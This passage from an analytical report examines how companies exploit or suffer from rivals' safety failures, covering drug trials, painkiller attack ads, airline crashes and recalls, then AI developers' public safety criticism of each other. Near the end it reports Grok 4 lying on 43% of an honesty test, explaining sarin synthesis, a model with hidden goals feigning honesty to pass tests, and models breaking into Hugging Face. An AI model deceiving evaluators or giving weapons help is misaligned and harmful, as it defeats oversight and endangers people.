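Heres and colleagues could not prove that these choices produced the results. They considered most of the choices subtle, and they thought company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. Pooling trials from all sponsors can also correct some of the bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine, which resolves the circular ranking in the earlier paper's title. But pooling corrects for bias only if the trials are biased in different directions, so it can't do this for a drug that competitors never test.

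More recent research confirms the pattern. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 earlier papers and found that company-sponsored studies were 34% more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the sponsor. Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. A 2024 paper by the economist Tamar Oostrom compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders, and found that a drug looked 36% more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Much of the gap came from results that companies didn't publish, and it shrank once companies had to register trials in advance. These studies mostly concern how well drugs work, but a sponsor can also choose doses and endpoints that make a drug look safer than it is.

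Heres and colleagues suggested that a company running a comparison should ask its competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's own drug. The competitor's expertise could then improve the trial before the results came in.

### Vioxx and Celebrex

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause bleeding ulcers. They block COX-2, an enzyme that contributes to pain and inflammation, but also COX-1, a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach. Celebrex and Merck's Vioxx, which both went on sale in 1999, mainly blocked COX-2, and their makers sold them as gentler on the stomach. The FDA still required both drugs to carry the usual ulcer warning, so each company ran a large trial to try to get it removed.

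Merck's VIGOR trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Serious stomach problems, such as ulcers and bleeding, occurred at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 4.5 on naproxen. This was a valuable advantage, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

The VIGOR article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The trial's cut-off for counting heart problems came a month before its cut-off for stomach problems, and the other three heart attacks happened between the two dates. The journal's editors complained in 2005 that at least two authors had known about these three in time to correct the article. The authors replied that they had followed the planned cut-off.

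The article also presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen, which thins the blood slightly, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them. But to account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for presenting this explanation to doctors without saying it was only a hypothesis. In April 2002 the FDA added the heart findings to Vioxx's label, along with the favorable ulcer findings.

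A Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel settled the question of the drug's cardiovascular risk. This time Merck compared Vioxx with a placebo. Among 2,586 patients, heart attacks, strokes and similar events were nearly twice as common on Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it.

The Celebrex trial, CLASS, compared the drug with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac, in about 8,000 patients. In September 2000 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published six months of results. The rate of serious ulcer complications, the planned measure, did not differ significantly between the groups, but a broader measure that included milder ulcers favoured Celebrex. The article did not say that the trial had run longer than six months. Over the full period, Celebrex's advantage in serious complications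 disappeared, because nearly all the later complications occurred in patients taking it. The FDA left the ulcer warning in place.

The two companies competed fiercely, and VIGOR gave Celebrex's sales representatives an obvious argument against Vioxx. Merck's training material prepared its representatives for doctors who had heard from "the competition" that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex. Merck also gave them a card that made Vioxx users look much less likely to die than users of older painkillers, based on data that left out VIGOR. Doctors therefore heard about the danger from one company's representatives and a denial from the other's, and had good reason to distrust both.

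In December 2004 a trial linked Celebrex to heart problems too. Of the patients on placebo, 1.0% had died of heart disease or had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, compared with 2.3% on a standard dose of Celebrex and 3.4% on a high one. Celebrex stayed on the market with a stronger warning, and in 2016 a trial of 24,000 patients found that at moderate doses it was no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. Nobody knew that when Celebrex's representatives were criticising Vioxx. Independent cardiologists had questioned the heart safety of both drugs in 2001, but neither company had completed a large trial designed to settle the question by the time Merck withdrew Vioxx.

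### OxyContin

When Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996, doctors already knew that its active ingredient, the opioid oxycodone, was addictive. Purdue's selling point was that the new tablet released the drug slowly over 12 hours. According to the FDA-approved label, this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", but Purdue had no clinical study showing that it did. A slow rise in the drug's level gives less of a high, but anyone could crush the tablet and get 12 hours' worth at once.

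Purdue's representatives made claims that went well beyond the label, and by 2000 OxyContin sales exceeded $1 billion a year. The FDA removed the sentence in 2001 and added its most serious kind of warning. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a felony, admitting that staff had promoted the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. The company agreed to pay $600 million, and three executives pleaded guilty to lesser charges and paid another $34.5 million. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sackler family, which owned the company.

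Other opioid makers could tell that Purdue's claim lacked evidence. At least one made a similar claim instead of challenging Purdue's. In 2004 the FDA warned Janssen about a card telling doctors that hospitals reported relatively little abuse of Duragesic, its fentanyl patch. Those counts were not adjusted for how many people used each drug, so they could not show that Duragesic was safer. Every company that sold a slow-release opioid stood to gain if doctors believed such drugs were hard to abuse, and exposing Purdue would have invited questions about its competitors' products.

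In 2010 Purdue introduced an OxyContin tablet that was harder to crush, and abuse of the drug fell. But research by the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula suggests that many users moved to heroin, so overdose deaths did not fall.

### Tylenol against everyone

Painkillers sold without a prescription face looser advertising rules because the Federal Trade Commission oversees their ads instead of the FDA. In a study described in Pharmacy Times' *After OTC Shift, Ads Deemphasize Drug Harms*, the share of ads that mentioned possible harms fell from 70% to 11% after drugs switched from prescription to over-the-counter sale.

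Competitors partly fill the gap by suing each other for false advertising under a federal law, the Lanham Act. For decades the main opponents were Johnson & Johnson, which then made Tylenol, and American Home Products, which made Advil and the aspirin brand Anacin. Tylenol (acetaminophen) is gentle on the stomach, but an overdose can destroy the liver. Aspirin and Advil (ibuprofen) can make the stomach bleed. In 1987, a judge in one of their cases wrote that "small nations have fought for their very survival with less resources". Another case concerned an Advil commercial in which the speaker said that Advil, like Tylenol, didn't upset their stomach. A court found that this falsely implied the two drugs were equally gentle and banned the claim, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 1988.

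These lawsuits could stop a false claim only after it had run and only if a competitor had the money and motive to sue. They also gave neither company a reason to publicise its own product's risks.

In 1996 the fight moved to television, where Advil's maker warned that Tylenol could damage the livers of people who drank alcohol, and Tylenol's maker warned that Advil could harm the stomach. The big networks eventually refused to show some of the commercials. The alcohol warning was justified, and the commercials may have helped get it onto labels, but the pressure for it began earlier. An FDA advisory panel recommended adding it to the label in 1993, and in 1994 a jury awarded more than $8 million to a man who needed a liver transplant after taking Tylenol while regularly drinking wine. In 1998 the FDA required an alcohol warning on all the common non-prescription painkillers, including Advil.

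### Who attacks whom

*Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015; final version 2016), an economics paper, measured this kind of rivalry in detail. It covered more than 4,000 television commercials for non-prescription painkillers from 2001 to 2005, and recorded the spending on each and which competitor it named or implied. The table shows spending in millions of dollars.

| Brand | Spent attacking others | Others spent attacking it |
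|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 78 | 328 |
| Advil | 182 | 43 |
| Aleve | 132 | 70 |
| Bayer aspirin | 30 | 39 |
| Motrin | 38 | 0 |
| Excedrin | 24 | 5 |

About two thirds of the spending on attack ads targeted Tylenol, the market leader. Motrin's ads never attacked Tylenol, because Johnson & Johnson owned both brands, and Bayer aspirin's ads never attacked Aleve, because Bayer owned both. Viewers could therefore learn about a brand's weaknesses only from companies that didn't own it.

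Attacks hurt the target more than they helped the attacker. A dollar spent on a comparison did about two thirds as much for the advertiser's own image as a dollar of plain self-promotion. Call this fraction λ. The attack has to earn the rest, 1 − λ, by driving customers away from the target. But only some of those customers go to the attacker, so the attack has to drive away a lot of them to be worthwhile. If the two brands are the same size, and a fraction d of the customers who leave either one go to the other, each dollar of attack costs the target

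(1 − λ)/d + λd.

With λ = 2/3 and d = 15%, the target loses about $2.32 in profit. Tylenol lost an estimated $1.91 for each dollar Advil spent attacking it, compared with 5 cents for each dollar Advil spent praising itself. Other brands often gained from these attacks: Advil gained 33 cents for each dollar Aleve spent attacking Tylenol. In a simulated ban on comparative advertising, every brand's profits rose, while prices and market shares barely changed.

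The model cannot show that such attacks are pure waste. It estimates the damage from what companies chose to spend, assuming they spent it wisely, and it counts an advertisement's effect on a brand's image whether or not the advertisement's claims are true. Comparisons that saved people from liver failure would therefore look the same in the model as comparisons that scared them for no reason.

### Did buyers learn the risks?

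*Information Content of Advertising* (Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte, 2012), an earlier study of the same commercials, counted the claims in them. Comparative commercials contained more specific claims about the products than other commercials did. But companies spent $614 million on commercials that called a painkiller fast and $510 million on ones that called it strong, compared with $293 million on ones that mentioned trust or safety. Warnings, including those about overdoses, ranked near the bottom, so even rivals that constantly attacked each other rarely spent money telling viewers how to avoid harm.

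People evidently did not learn enough about Tylenol's main danger, which is liver damage from an overdose. Anne Larson and colleagues followed 662 patients with acute liver failure at 22 American hospitals. Acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, caused 42% of the cases, and its share rose from 28% in 1998 to 51% in 2003. About half of the acetaminophen overdoses were accidental. Many other medicines contain acetaminophen, and painkiller companies had little reason to advertise that.

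Buyers did respond when the government issued a warning. In December 2004 the FDA announced that naproxen, the drug in Aleve, might raise the risk of heart attack or stroke, and Aleve's sales fell by more than half by the end of January. The warning seems to have been mistaken. A 2013 analysis of several hundred trials found no clear increase in heart attacks or strokes among people taking naproxen, but it did find one among people taking high doses of the drugs naproxen was compared with.

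Comparisons may also mislead people. FDA researchers showed 1,934 people advertisements for an invented arthritis drug, some of which compared it with another drug. RAPS's *Comparative Claims in Advertising Make Drugs Seem Safer, More Effective* reported that such comparisons could persuade people that a drug was safer and more effective than its competitor.

As with cars, labels and products mostly changed after someone outside the market acted. In 2009 the FDA required prominent warnings about liver damage on acetaminophen and about stomach bleeding on aspirin, ibuprofen and similar drugs. Johnson & Johnson lowered the maximum daily dose on Extra Strength Tylenol in 2011, after an FDA panel called for a lower limit.

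### Competition that nobody advertises

Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, compete mostly on price. Pharmacists and patients can't see how carefully a factory was run. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, studied whether this competition affects quality. They compared the number of competing versions of each drug with 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014 (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*).

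More competition was associated with more recalls for serious defects, those that could kill or injure patients, and with fewer recalls for minor ones such as small labelling mistakes. A company has little choice about recalling a dangerous drug, but managers can often decide whether a minor fault deserves a recall. Ball and colleagues therefore suspect that competition both lowered manufacturing standards and led managers to overlook small problems.

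The finding is more convincing because the two kinds of recall moved in opposite directions. If drugs with many competitors had simply attracted more inspections, both kinds should have risen. Still, this is a correlation, and it concerns competition on price, not on safety claims. It matters here because the total number of recalls would mislead anyone comparing companies, as a company that stopped reporting minor faults would look better.

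### Hazards that rivals exposed and hazards they hid

Rivalry between drug makers exposed some real dangers. Tylenol's maker had an incentive to tell people that aspirin and ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and Advil's maker had an incentive to warn that Tylenol can harm the liver in people who drink alcohol. Celebrex's sales force was right that Vioxx had a heart problem. In each case, the critic's own product lacked the hazard or seemed to at the time.

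The failures did more harm. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and OxyContin helped to start an epidemic of addiction. Competitors did not stop either drug, and Janssen used the same kind of argument as Purdue. This comparison slightly understates the benefits of rivalry, because a hazard that a competitor exposes early causes no scandal and is easy to forget. But even in the favourable cases, a competitor's warning alone rarely changed a drug's label.

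Competition did help indirectly. Merck ran VIGOR, and Celebrex's maker ran CLASS, because a claim that a drug was safer for the stomach was valuable and the FDA would not allow it without a large trial. To get the claim, the companies also had to give the FDA their unfavorable results. The FDA published its reviews of both trials for public meetings in February 2001. Outside researchers used the reviews to find months of CLASS data missing from the published paper, and to question Vioxx's effect on the heart more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

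## Does a firm gain from a rival's accident?

When Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, the people taking it needed another painkiller, and Celebrex was an obvious choice. But the withdrawal also gave their doctors a reason to distrust Celebrex, which worked in much the same way.

When a firm has an accident, some of its customers may move to rivals, which is called switching. The accident may also affect demand for, or trust in, the rest of the industry. This effect is called spillover, and it is usually harmful. A firm that attacks a rival over an accident draws attention to it, which can increase both switching and spillover. Whether the attack benefits the firm depends on which effect is larger.

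Suppose the firm that had the accident has A customers and loses a fraction x of them, and a fraction d of those who leave go to one particular rival. That rival has B customers of its own, and a fraction y of them leave because they no longer trust the industry. The rival's net gain is

xdA − yB.

If a firm with 100 customers loses 20 of them after an accident and half of those go to a rival, the rival gains 10. If the accident also drives away 5% of the rival's own customers, a rival that started with 100 customers has a net gain of five, while one that started with 300 has a net loss of five. A big firm therefore has more to lose than a small one from frightening customers across the market.

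### Passengers after a crash

Savage summarises Wong and Yeh's 2003 study of airline crashes in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999. An airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic, and the loss lasted two and a half months on average. Traffic on other airlines also fell temporarily, by about 5%.

If two airlines carry 100 passengers each and one has a crash, these figures imply that the airline that crashed will carry 78 and its rival 95. The rival's market share rises from 50% to 55%, but it carries five fewer passengers. Some of the 22 passengers who left the first airline may well have switched to the rival. If eight did, 13 of the rival's own passengers must have stopped flying. In a market with five airlines of this size, the four that had no crash would lose 20 passengers between them, almost as many as the one that did.

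The American evidence is less clear. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared airlines' traffic after fatal accidents with the traffic expected without them. Rose reports that for accidents from 1960 to 1977, they found virtually no effect on the airline involved. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated a total loss of 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it in the first two months. This estimate was barely significant, but Savage notes that airlines may have cut fares after a crash, which would hide part of the loss.

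Other airlines' traffic hardly changed on average. After the eight largest accidents, which each killed at least 100 people, it may have risen by about 1% for a month. Rose doubts the implication that most people who avoided the crash airline did not fly at all, and switching would be hard to detect in data like these. If an airline with a tenth of the market lost 10% of its passengers for a month and all of them switched, the other airlines' traffic would rise by only 1.1%. The American results therefore neither rule out switching nor confirm the spillover found in Taiwan.

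Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that, across 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. They considered this very small compared with the total cost of a fatal crash to society. It is also much less than the revenue airlines appeared to lose after the 13 later accidents, an average of more than $100 million, so at least one of the two estimates is probably far from correct.

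Blame may affect the size of the loss. Rose describes a study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, who separated 34 crashes caused by pilot error from 22 in which the airline was not at fault. The airline's shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day after a pilot-error crash and by roughly half as much after the others, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that investors reacted the same way to both kinds of crash. If the difference is real, a rival could get more customers to switch by persuading them that an accident was the firm's fault.

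### Rivals' share prices

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can capture effects that a few months of traffic figures would miss, such as the cost of stricter regulation. Researchers calculate the abnormal return, which is a share's return after an accident minus the return they would have expected given how the whole market moved.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two effects. Passengers who avoid an airline can switch only to another that flies where they want to go. Switching should therefore help airlines whose markets overlap with those of the crash airline, while a general fear of flying should hurt airlines whether they overlap or not. In simplified form, they estimated

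abnormal return = a + b × overlap,

where a negative value of a indicates spillover and a positive value of b indicates switching. They found evidence of both. To take invented numbers, suppose that a is −1%, b is 3%, and overlap runs from 0 to 1. An airline that shared no markets with the crash airline would lose 1% of its value, one with an overlap of a third would break even, and one with complete overlap would gain 2%. An average across all rivals could come out near zero and conceal these differences.

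The effect on rivals also depends on how many people die. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho and colleagues, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares fell after large disasters but rose somewhat after crashes that killed few people. A large disaster stays in the news for weeks and may make people afraid of flying in general. The fall in rivals' shares is hard to reconcile with the small rise in their traffic after the eight largest American crashes, but that rise was very uncertain.

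An accident at one firm can hurt rivals that use the same equipment. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, and the FAA soon grounded every DC-10. Rose reports that on news of the grounding, American's shares fell by 5.3% and those of other airlines that owned many DC-10s fell by 2.9%, while airlines without the plane were unaffected. The grounding spread the damage to other DC-10 owners, and passengers' opinions had little to do with it, since nobody could fly on a grounded plane.

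*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) covers eight events in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal, beginning with the panel that tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight that January. The table gives average abnormal returns from the trading day before each event to five trading days after it.

| Companies | Average abnormal return |
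|---|---|
| Boeing | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +3.9% |
| Embraer | +3.6% |
| Airlines with the most Boeing planes in their fleets | −2.2% |
| Airlines with the fewest | +1.6% |

Investors evidently treated the problem as Boeing's own and expected its competitors to win orders, but airlines that depended on Boeing suffered too. The percentages deserve some caution because four of the eight events took place between March 1 and March 11, so some trading days are counted several times. Cró and colleagues used statistical tests designed for overlapping events, but those tests cannot make the four events independent.

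Aircraft makers generally avoid attacking each other over safety, so Airbus probably didn't have to say anything to get this gain. Studies of this kind can show that a firm benefits from a rival's accident, but not that talking about the accident would increase the benefit.

### Recalls

In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that recalls cost the shareholders of drug and car companies far more than the direct expense of the recall, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too. Three years later George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected problems in the data on car recalls and found little evidence that a recall affected the share price of either the company or its competitors. The whole literature should be read with caution, because a few wrong dates or badly chosen events can make a study show an effect on competitors that never happened.

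In 1994, David Dranove and Chris Olsen studied announcements that particular drugs were dangerous. Competitors' shares also fell after these announcements, but they thought this was most likely because investors expected tougher regulation, not because patients were abandoning other companies' drugs. If they were right, a company could keep all its customers and still lose money from a rival's scandal.

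A more recent study of cars, Borah and Tellis's *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (2016), followed online comments about 48 models made by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model tended to produce complaints about others, both within a brand and between competing brands in the same segment. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, so trouble at Toyota was a greater risk to Honda than to Chrysler. It was also stronger from a dominant brand to a weaker one than the other way round. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, 67 to 74% of the effect of negative comments was shared with one or more other brands.

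When the market leader has an accident, a small company has few customers to lose and many to win, but people may also be quicker to assume that the small company has the same problem.

A recall in China, by contrast, seems to have helped rivals. In October 2014 Volkswagen recalled 563,605 of its New Sagitar cars because part of the rear axle could break. In *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) tracked 62 competing models in 308 parts of the country and estimated that the recall raised those models' sales by 35.3% on average.

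Volkswagen cannot have lost enough customers to account for a 35% increase in its competitors' sales. It had built the recalled cars over about three years, at roughly 15,000 a month. Sales of the 62 competing models totaled nearly 390,000 cars a month over the period, based on averages reported by Fang and colleagues. If the 35% increase applied evenly to all of them, it would mean around 100,000 extra cars a month. Fang and colleagues compared sales before and after the recall without a control group of similar cars unaffected by it, so anything else that raised car sales that autumn could have inflated their estimate. Competitors may well have gained from the recall, but probably by much less than 35%.

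### What rivals say afterwards

The same study has better evidence on how competitors behave, because it measured their newspaper and magazine advertising week by week. After the recall, competitors spent 71% less on advertisements about quality and 25% more on advertisements about price. Their spending on general brand advertisements did not change significantly. The drop in quality advertising suggests that they did not see the recall as a chance to show that their own cars were safer. Fang and colleagues infer that competitors wanted Volkswagen's customers but feared that talking about quality would make buyers wonder whether other brands had the same fault.

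The models most like the Sagitar, those its buyers had also looked up while shopping, cut their quality and price advertising more than other models did. But models from Volkswagen's own joint venture spent more on quality advertising after the recall. Buyers were likely to suspect these models anyway, so advertising less would not have protected them.

After the recall, competitors' sales rose less where they advertised more, and only advertisements about quality appeared to have this effect. But competitors may have chosen to advertise more where they already expected weak sales, so the advertising may have done less damage than the figures suggest.

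General Motors was bolder in 2010, when Toyota recalled cars whose accelerator pedals could stick. GM offered incentives to Toyota owners who switched, and its marketing chief told reporters that all of GM's vehicles were safe. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the GM brands advertised heavily at the time used the same pedal as Toyota, so customers who switched to avoid the pedal could have ended up with it again.

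Drug companies also have to choose which products to promote after a rival's recall, because their sales representatives have limited time with each doctor. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* (Bala, Bhardwaj and Chintagunta, 2017) notes that a recall can change how doctors see a whole class of drugs, so competitors have to defend the class as well as their own product. Companies usually put more sales effort into the drug that the recall affects most directly, but in the paper's model this can be a mistake. If doctors are losing confidence in the whole class, or if the company sells something more profitable in another class, the representatives' time may be more profitably spent on other drugs. Promoting Celebrex was therefore not necessarily the most profitable response for its owner when Vioxx was withdrawn in late 2004.

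Three experiments in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) help explain why companies are so cautious. They tested when a scandal at one brand damages people's beliefs about others. A scandal spreads more easily when the brand at fault is typical of its category and when a competitor resembles it on the feature that went wrong. For the scandal to spread, people have to be reminded of the competitor and think that the first brand's failure is evidence about it.

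Roehm and Tybout also tested what happened when a competitor denied having the problem. The denial helped if people already suspected the competitor had it, but backfired if they didn't, because it made them consider the possibility. A company therefore needs to know what its customers already believe before it says its product is different.

Borah and Tellis found that advertisements apologising for a recall harmed both the company that ran them and its competitors, perhaps by telling more people about the recall. An attack advertisement would also spread news of the recall, so it could do the same harm, but the study did not test this.

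### AI developers

There is little evidence on how one AI developer's incident affects other developers' customers, share prices or public trust, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in the summer of 2026, so they had no daily share price to study. Google and Meta did, but their share prices depend mostly on advertising and other businesses. Customer numbers are also a poor measure, because a new model can change them more than an incident does. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents within weeks of each other that summer, so neither can serve as the incident-free rival in a comparison.

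Airlines and carmakers therefore have to serve as a guide, though an imperfect one. A frightened passenger can drive or stay at home, but a company that has built its software around AI agents may have no good alternative except another developer's agents. This makes customers more likely to switch to a rival than to stop using agents. But frontier developers build similar systems in similar ways, so customers and legislators can reasonably treat one developer's incident as information about the rest. Many incidents also harm outsiders rather than customers. In those cases few customers may leave, and the largest effect on competitors could be new regulation.

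### When an attack pays

A firm that gains from a rival's accident without saying anything should attack only if the attack itself brings in more than it costs. It has to win additional customers, beyond those who would have switched anyway, and they have to be worth more than the customers it scares away. This is most likely when:

- the fault clearly belongs to the rival and the attacker's product visibly lacks it;
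- the two firms compete for the same customers, who can switch easily and have few alternatives outside the industry;
- the attacker is small and the rival is large, unless people assume that small firms copy the leader's mistakes;
- the accident is serious enough to make people leave the rival but not so shocking that they turn against the whole industry;
- regulators are unlikely to respond with rules that cost the attacker as much as its rival;
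- the attacker is unlikely to have a similar accident soon.

It is hard for a firm to judge whether it meets the final condition if its products closely resemble its rival's. Celebrex's representatives presumably thought they met it when they warned doctors about Vioxx, but a trial later linked their own drug to heart problems.

Even when all of this favours an attack, the attack need not improve any firm's safety practice. Customers respond to their beliefs about the two products, so GM could hope to win over Toyota's customers without making its own cars safer. The firm under attack has a reason to fix the fault, but only if customers will notice the repair. Otherwise it may get more for its money from a discount or an advertising campaign.

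The winner may also use its advantage for something other than safety. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found in *Product Recalls and New Product Development* that American medical device companies developed new products more slowly after their own recalls and faster after a competitor's. A new device may be safer than the old one, but the research measured development speed, not how carefully companies tested their products. An AI developer that responded the same way to a rival's incident would release its next model sooner.

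## How do AI developers use safety against each other?

AI developers criticise each other's safety by name, which airlines almost never do. The table lists seven examples from July 2025 to July 2026.

| When | Critic and target | Charge | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, against xAI | It released a model without a safety report | Published a report and a safety framework in August |
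| August 2025 | Nvidia, against Anthropic | It lobbies for rules that would hurt open models | Stood by its proposals |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk of xAI, against OpenAI | ChatGPT has caused deaths | Pointed to deaths linked to Tesla's Autopilot |
| March 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, against OpenAI | Its Pentagon deal is "safety theater" | Revised the contract, which others had also criticised |
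| April 2026 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, against Anthropic | Its marketing of the Claude Mythos model | No known change |
| June 2026 | Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, against Anthropic | Its governance is untested | No known change |
| July 2026 | John Schulman of Thinking Machines, against OpenAI | It has said too little about the Hugging Face break-in | Promised a technical report |

Some of these critics pointed to something outsiders could check, such as a missing report, while others attacked a rival's motives or character. A company can fix a missing report by publishing it, but it can't settle an accusation of bad faith by publishing anything.

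### The missing report at xAI

Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card. Shortly before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, collected the reactions of safety researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to comment on a competitor, but that xAI's behaviour was "completely irresponsible". He complained about the missing system card and said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless".

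The critics were right that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. The critics' guesses about what had happened inside the company were less well supported. Marks wrote that other developers at least did something to assess safety before release and document the results, and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Theory predicts this pattern, since a rival can test a released model but can't see the work behind it.

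OpenAI and Google had both recently released models before their system cards were ready. Barak did not mention this in any of the remarks Al-Sibai quotes. Marks acknowledged that both companies "have issues", but this was an easy concession because both compete with Anthropic.

Microsoft's independent evaluation supports the criticism of Grok 4. It found the model less aligned than others it had evaluated and sold in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, but it was also selling access to Grok 4, so it had a reason not to exaggerate the model's faults.

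On August 20, six weeks after the release, xAI published a system card and a safety framework. Under the framework (xAI, 2025), a model is acceptable for release if it lies on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. MASK compares a model's answer in a situation where a lie would be useful with the belief it states in a neutral setting, and counts a lie if the two conflict. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, so it passed.

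In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch, a blogger who tracks AI companies' safety work, argued that this limit was far too lenient and measured the wrong thing. A model with hidden goals could behave honestly in tests to get released. The figure also makes dishonest models look more honest than they are, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. A draft of the framework included example limits on dangerous capabilities, but xAI dropped them from the final version.

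After xAI published the card, which reported that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests, the same blogger found that the model still explained how to make the nerve agent sarin. About a week later, it refused. So a safeguard improved, at least against simple requests, but only after the documents had come out and an outsider had compared them with the product.

The rivals' criticism probably hastened the publication of the card and framework, but other pressures could have been enough to prompt it. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, wrote that the watchdog Midas Project had already found that xAI missed its May 10 deadline for the framework. New European Union rules for developers of general-purpose models also took effect on August 2.

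xAI kept publishing model cards after the quarrel died down. It released the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and a card for Grok 4.20 the following April (xAI, 2026). But by then California law required transparency from large developers, and xAI's revised framework of December 2025 (xAI, 2025) says that it complies with that law. The later reports would therefore probably have appeared even if no competitor had complained.

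### Counting deaths

On January 20, 2026, Musk wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." He was sharing a post that blamed the chatbot for nine deaths, five of them suicides. In a reply reported by NDTV (2026), Altman called the cases "tragic and complicated" and said almost a billion people used ChatGPT, some in very fragile mental states. He then wrote that "apparently more than 50 people have died" in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driving software.

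Altman's figure may be too high, since NDTV cites a 2024 report that linked Autopilot to nearly 1,000 crashes and over two dozen deaths. But neither man's total is much evidence about safety. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so we would expect roughly 90,000 suicides a year among a billion ChatGPT users even if the chatbot had no effect. Nine deaths therefore can't show that ChatGPT is dangerous on average. Whether it did harm in those nine cases depends on what it told each person, not on how many people use it. Similarly, the number of Autopilot deaths means little without the distance driven and the death rate of comparable drivers.

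Musk did not mention Grok, which for weeks had let users generate nonconsensual pornographic images of women and children (CNN, 2026). He was also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for up to $134 billion. Altman noticed the omission and accused Musk of taking "every accusation is a confession" very far. But Altman also changed the subject by bringing up Tesla's safety, which has no bearing on whether ChatGPT protects suicidal users.

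Nobody has traced any change at either company to this exchange. X did restrict Grok's image tools, but in response to a much wider backlash. Musk had named a real hazard but had not identified a particular safeguard that OpenAI lacked. At other times, he had complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive.

### Motive and character

Amodei's leaked memo about OpenAI's Pentagon deal covered much more than the contract. Goldman reported that he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had recently called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl campaigns "clearly dishonest".

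OpenAI revised the contract, but it could not answer an accusation of lying that way. Goldman also pointed out that commercial pressure had weakened safety commitments at both companies. Amodei had faced the same accusation a few months before the memo. Fortune (2025) reported that he denied in an interview that Anthropic was engaged in "safety theater" and later said on a podcast that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

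In April 2026 Altman attacked Anthropic's marketing of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* explains that Anthropic had given the model to selected defenders so that they could repair their systems first. The danger was evidently real, because three months later OpenAI's own models used a previously unknown software flaw while breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Warnings of this kind still deserve some suspicion, because they also advertise the product's capabilities.

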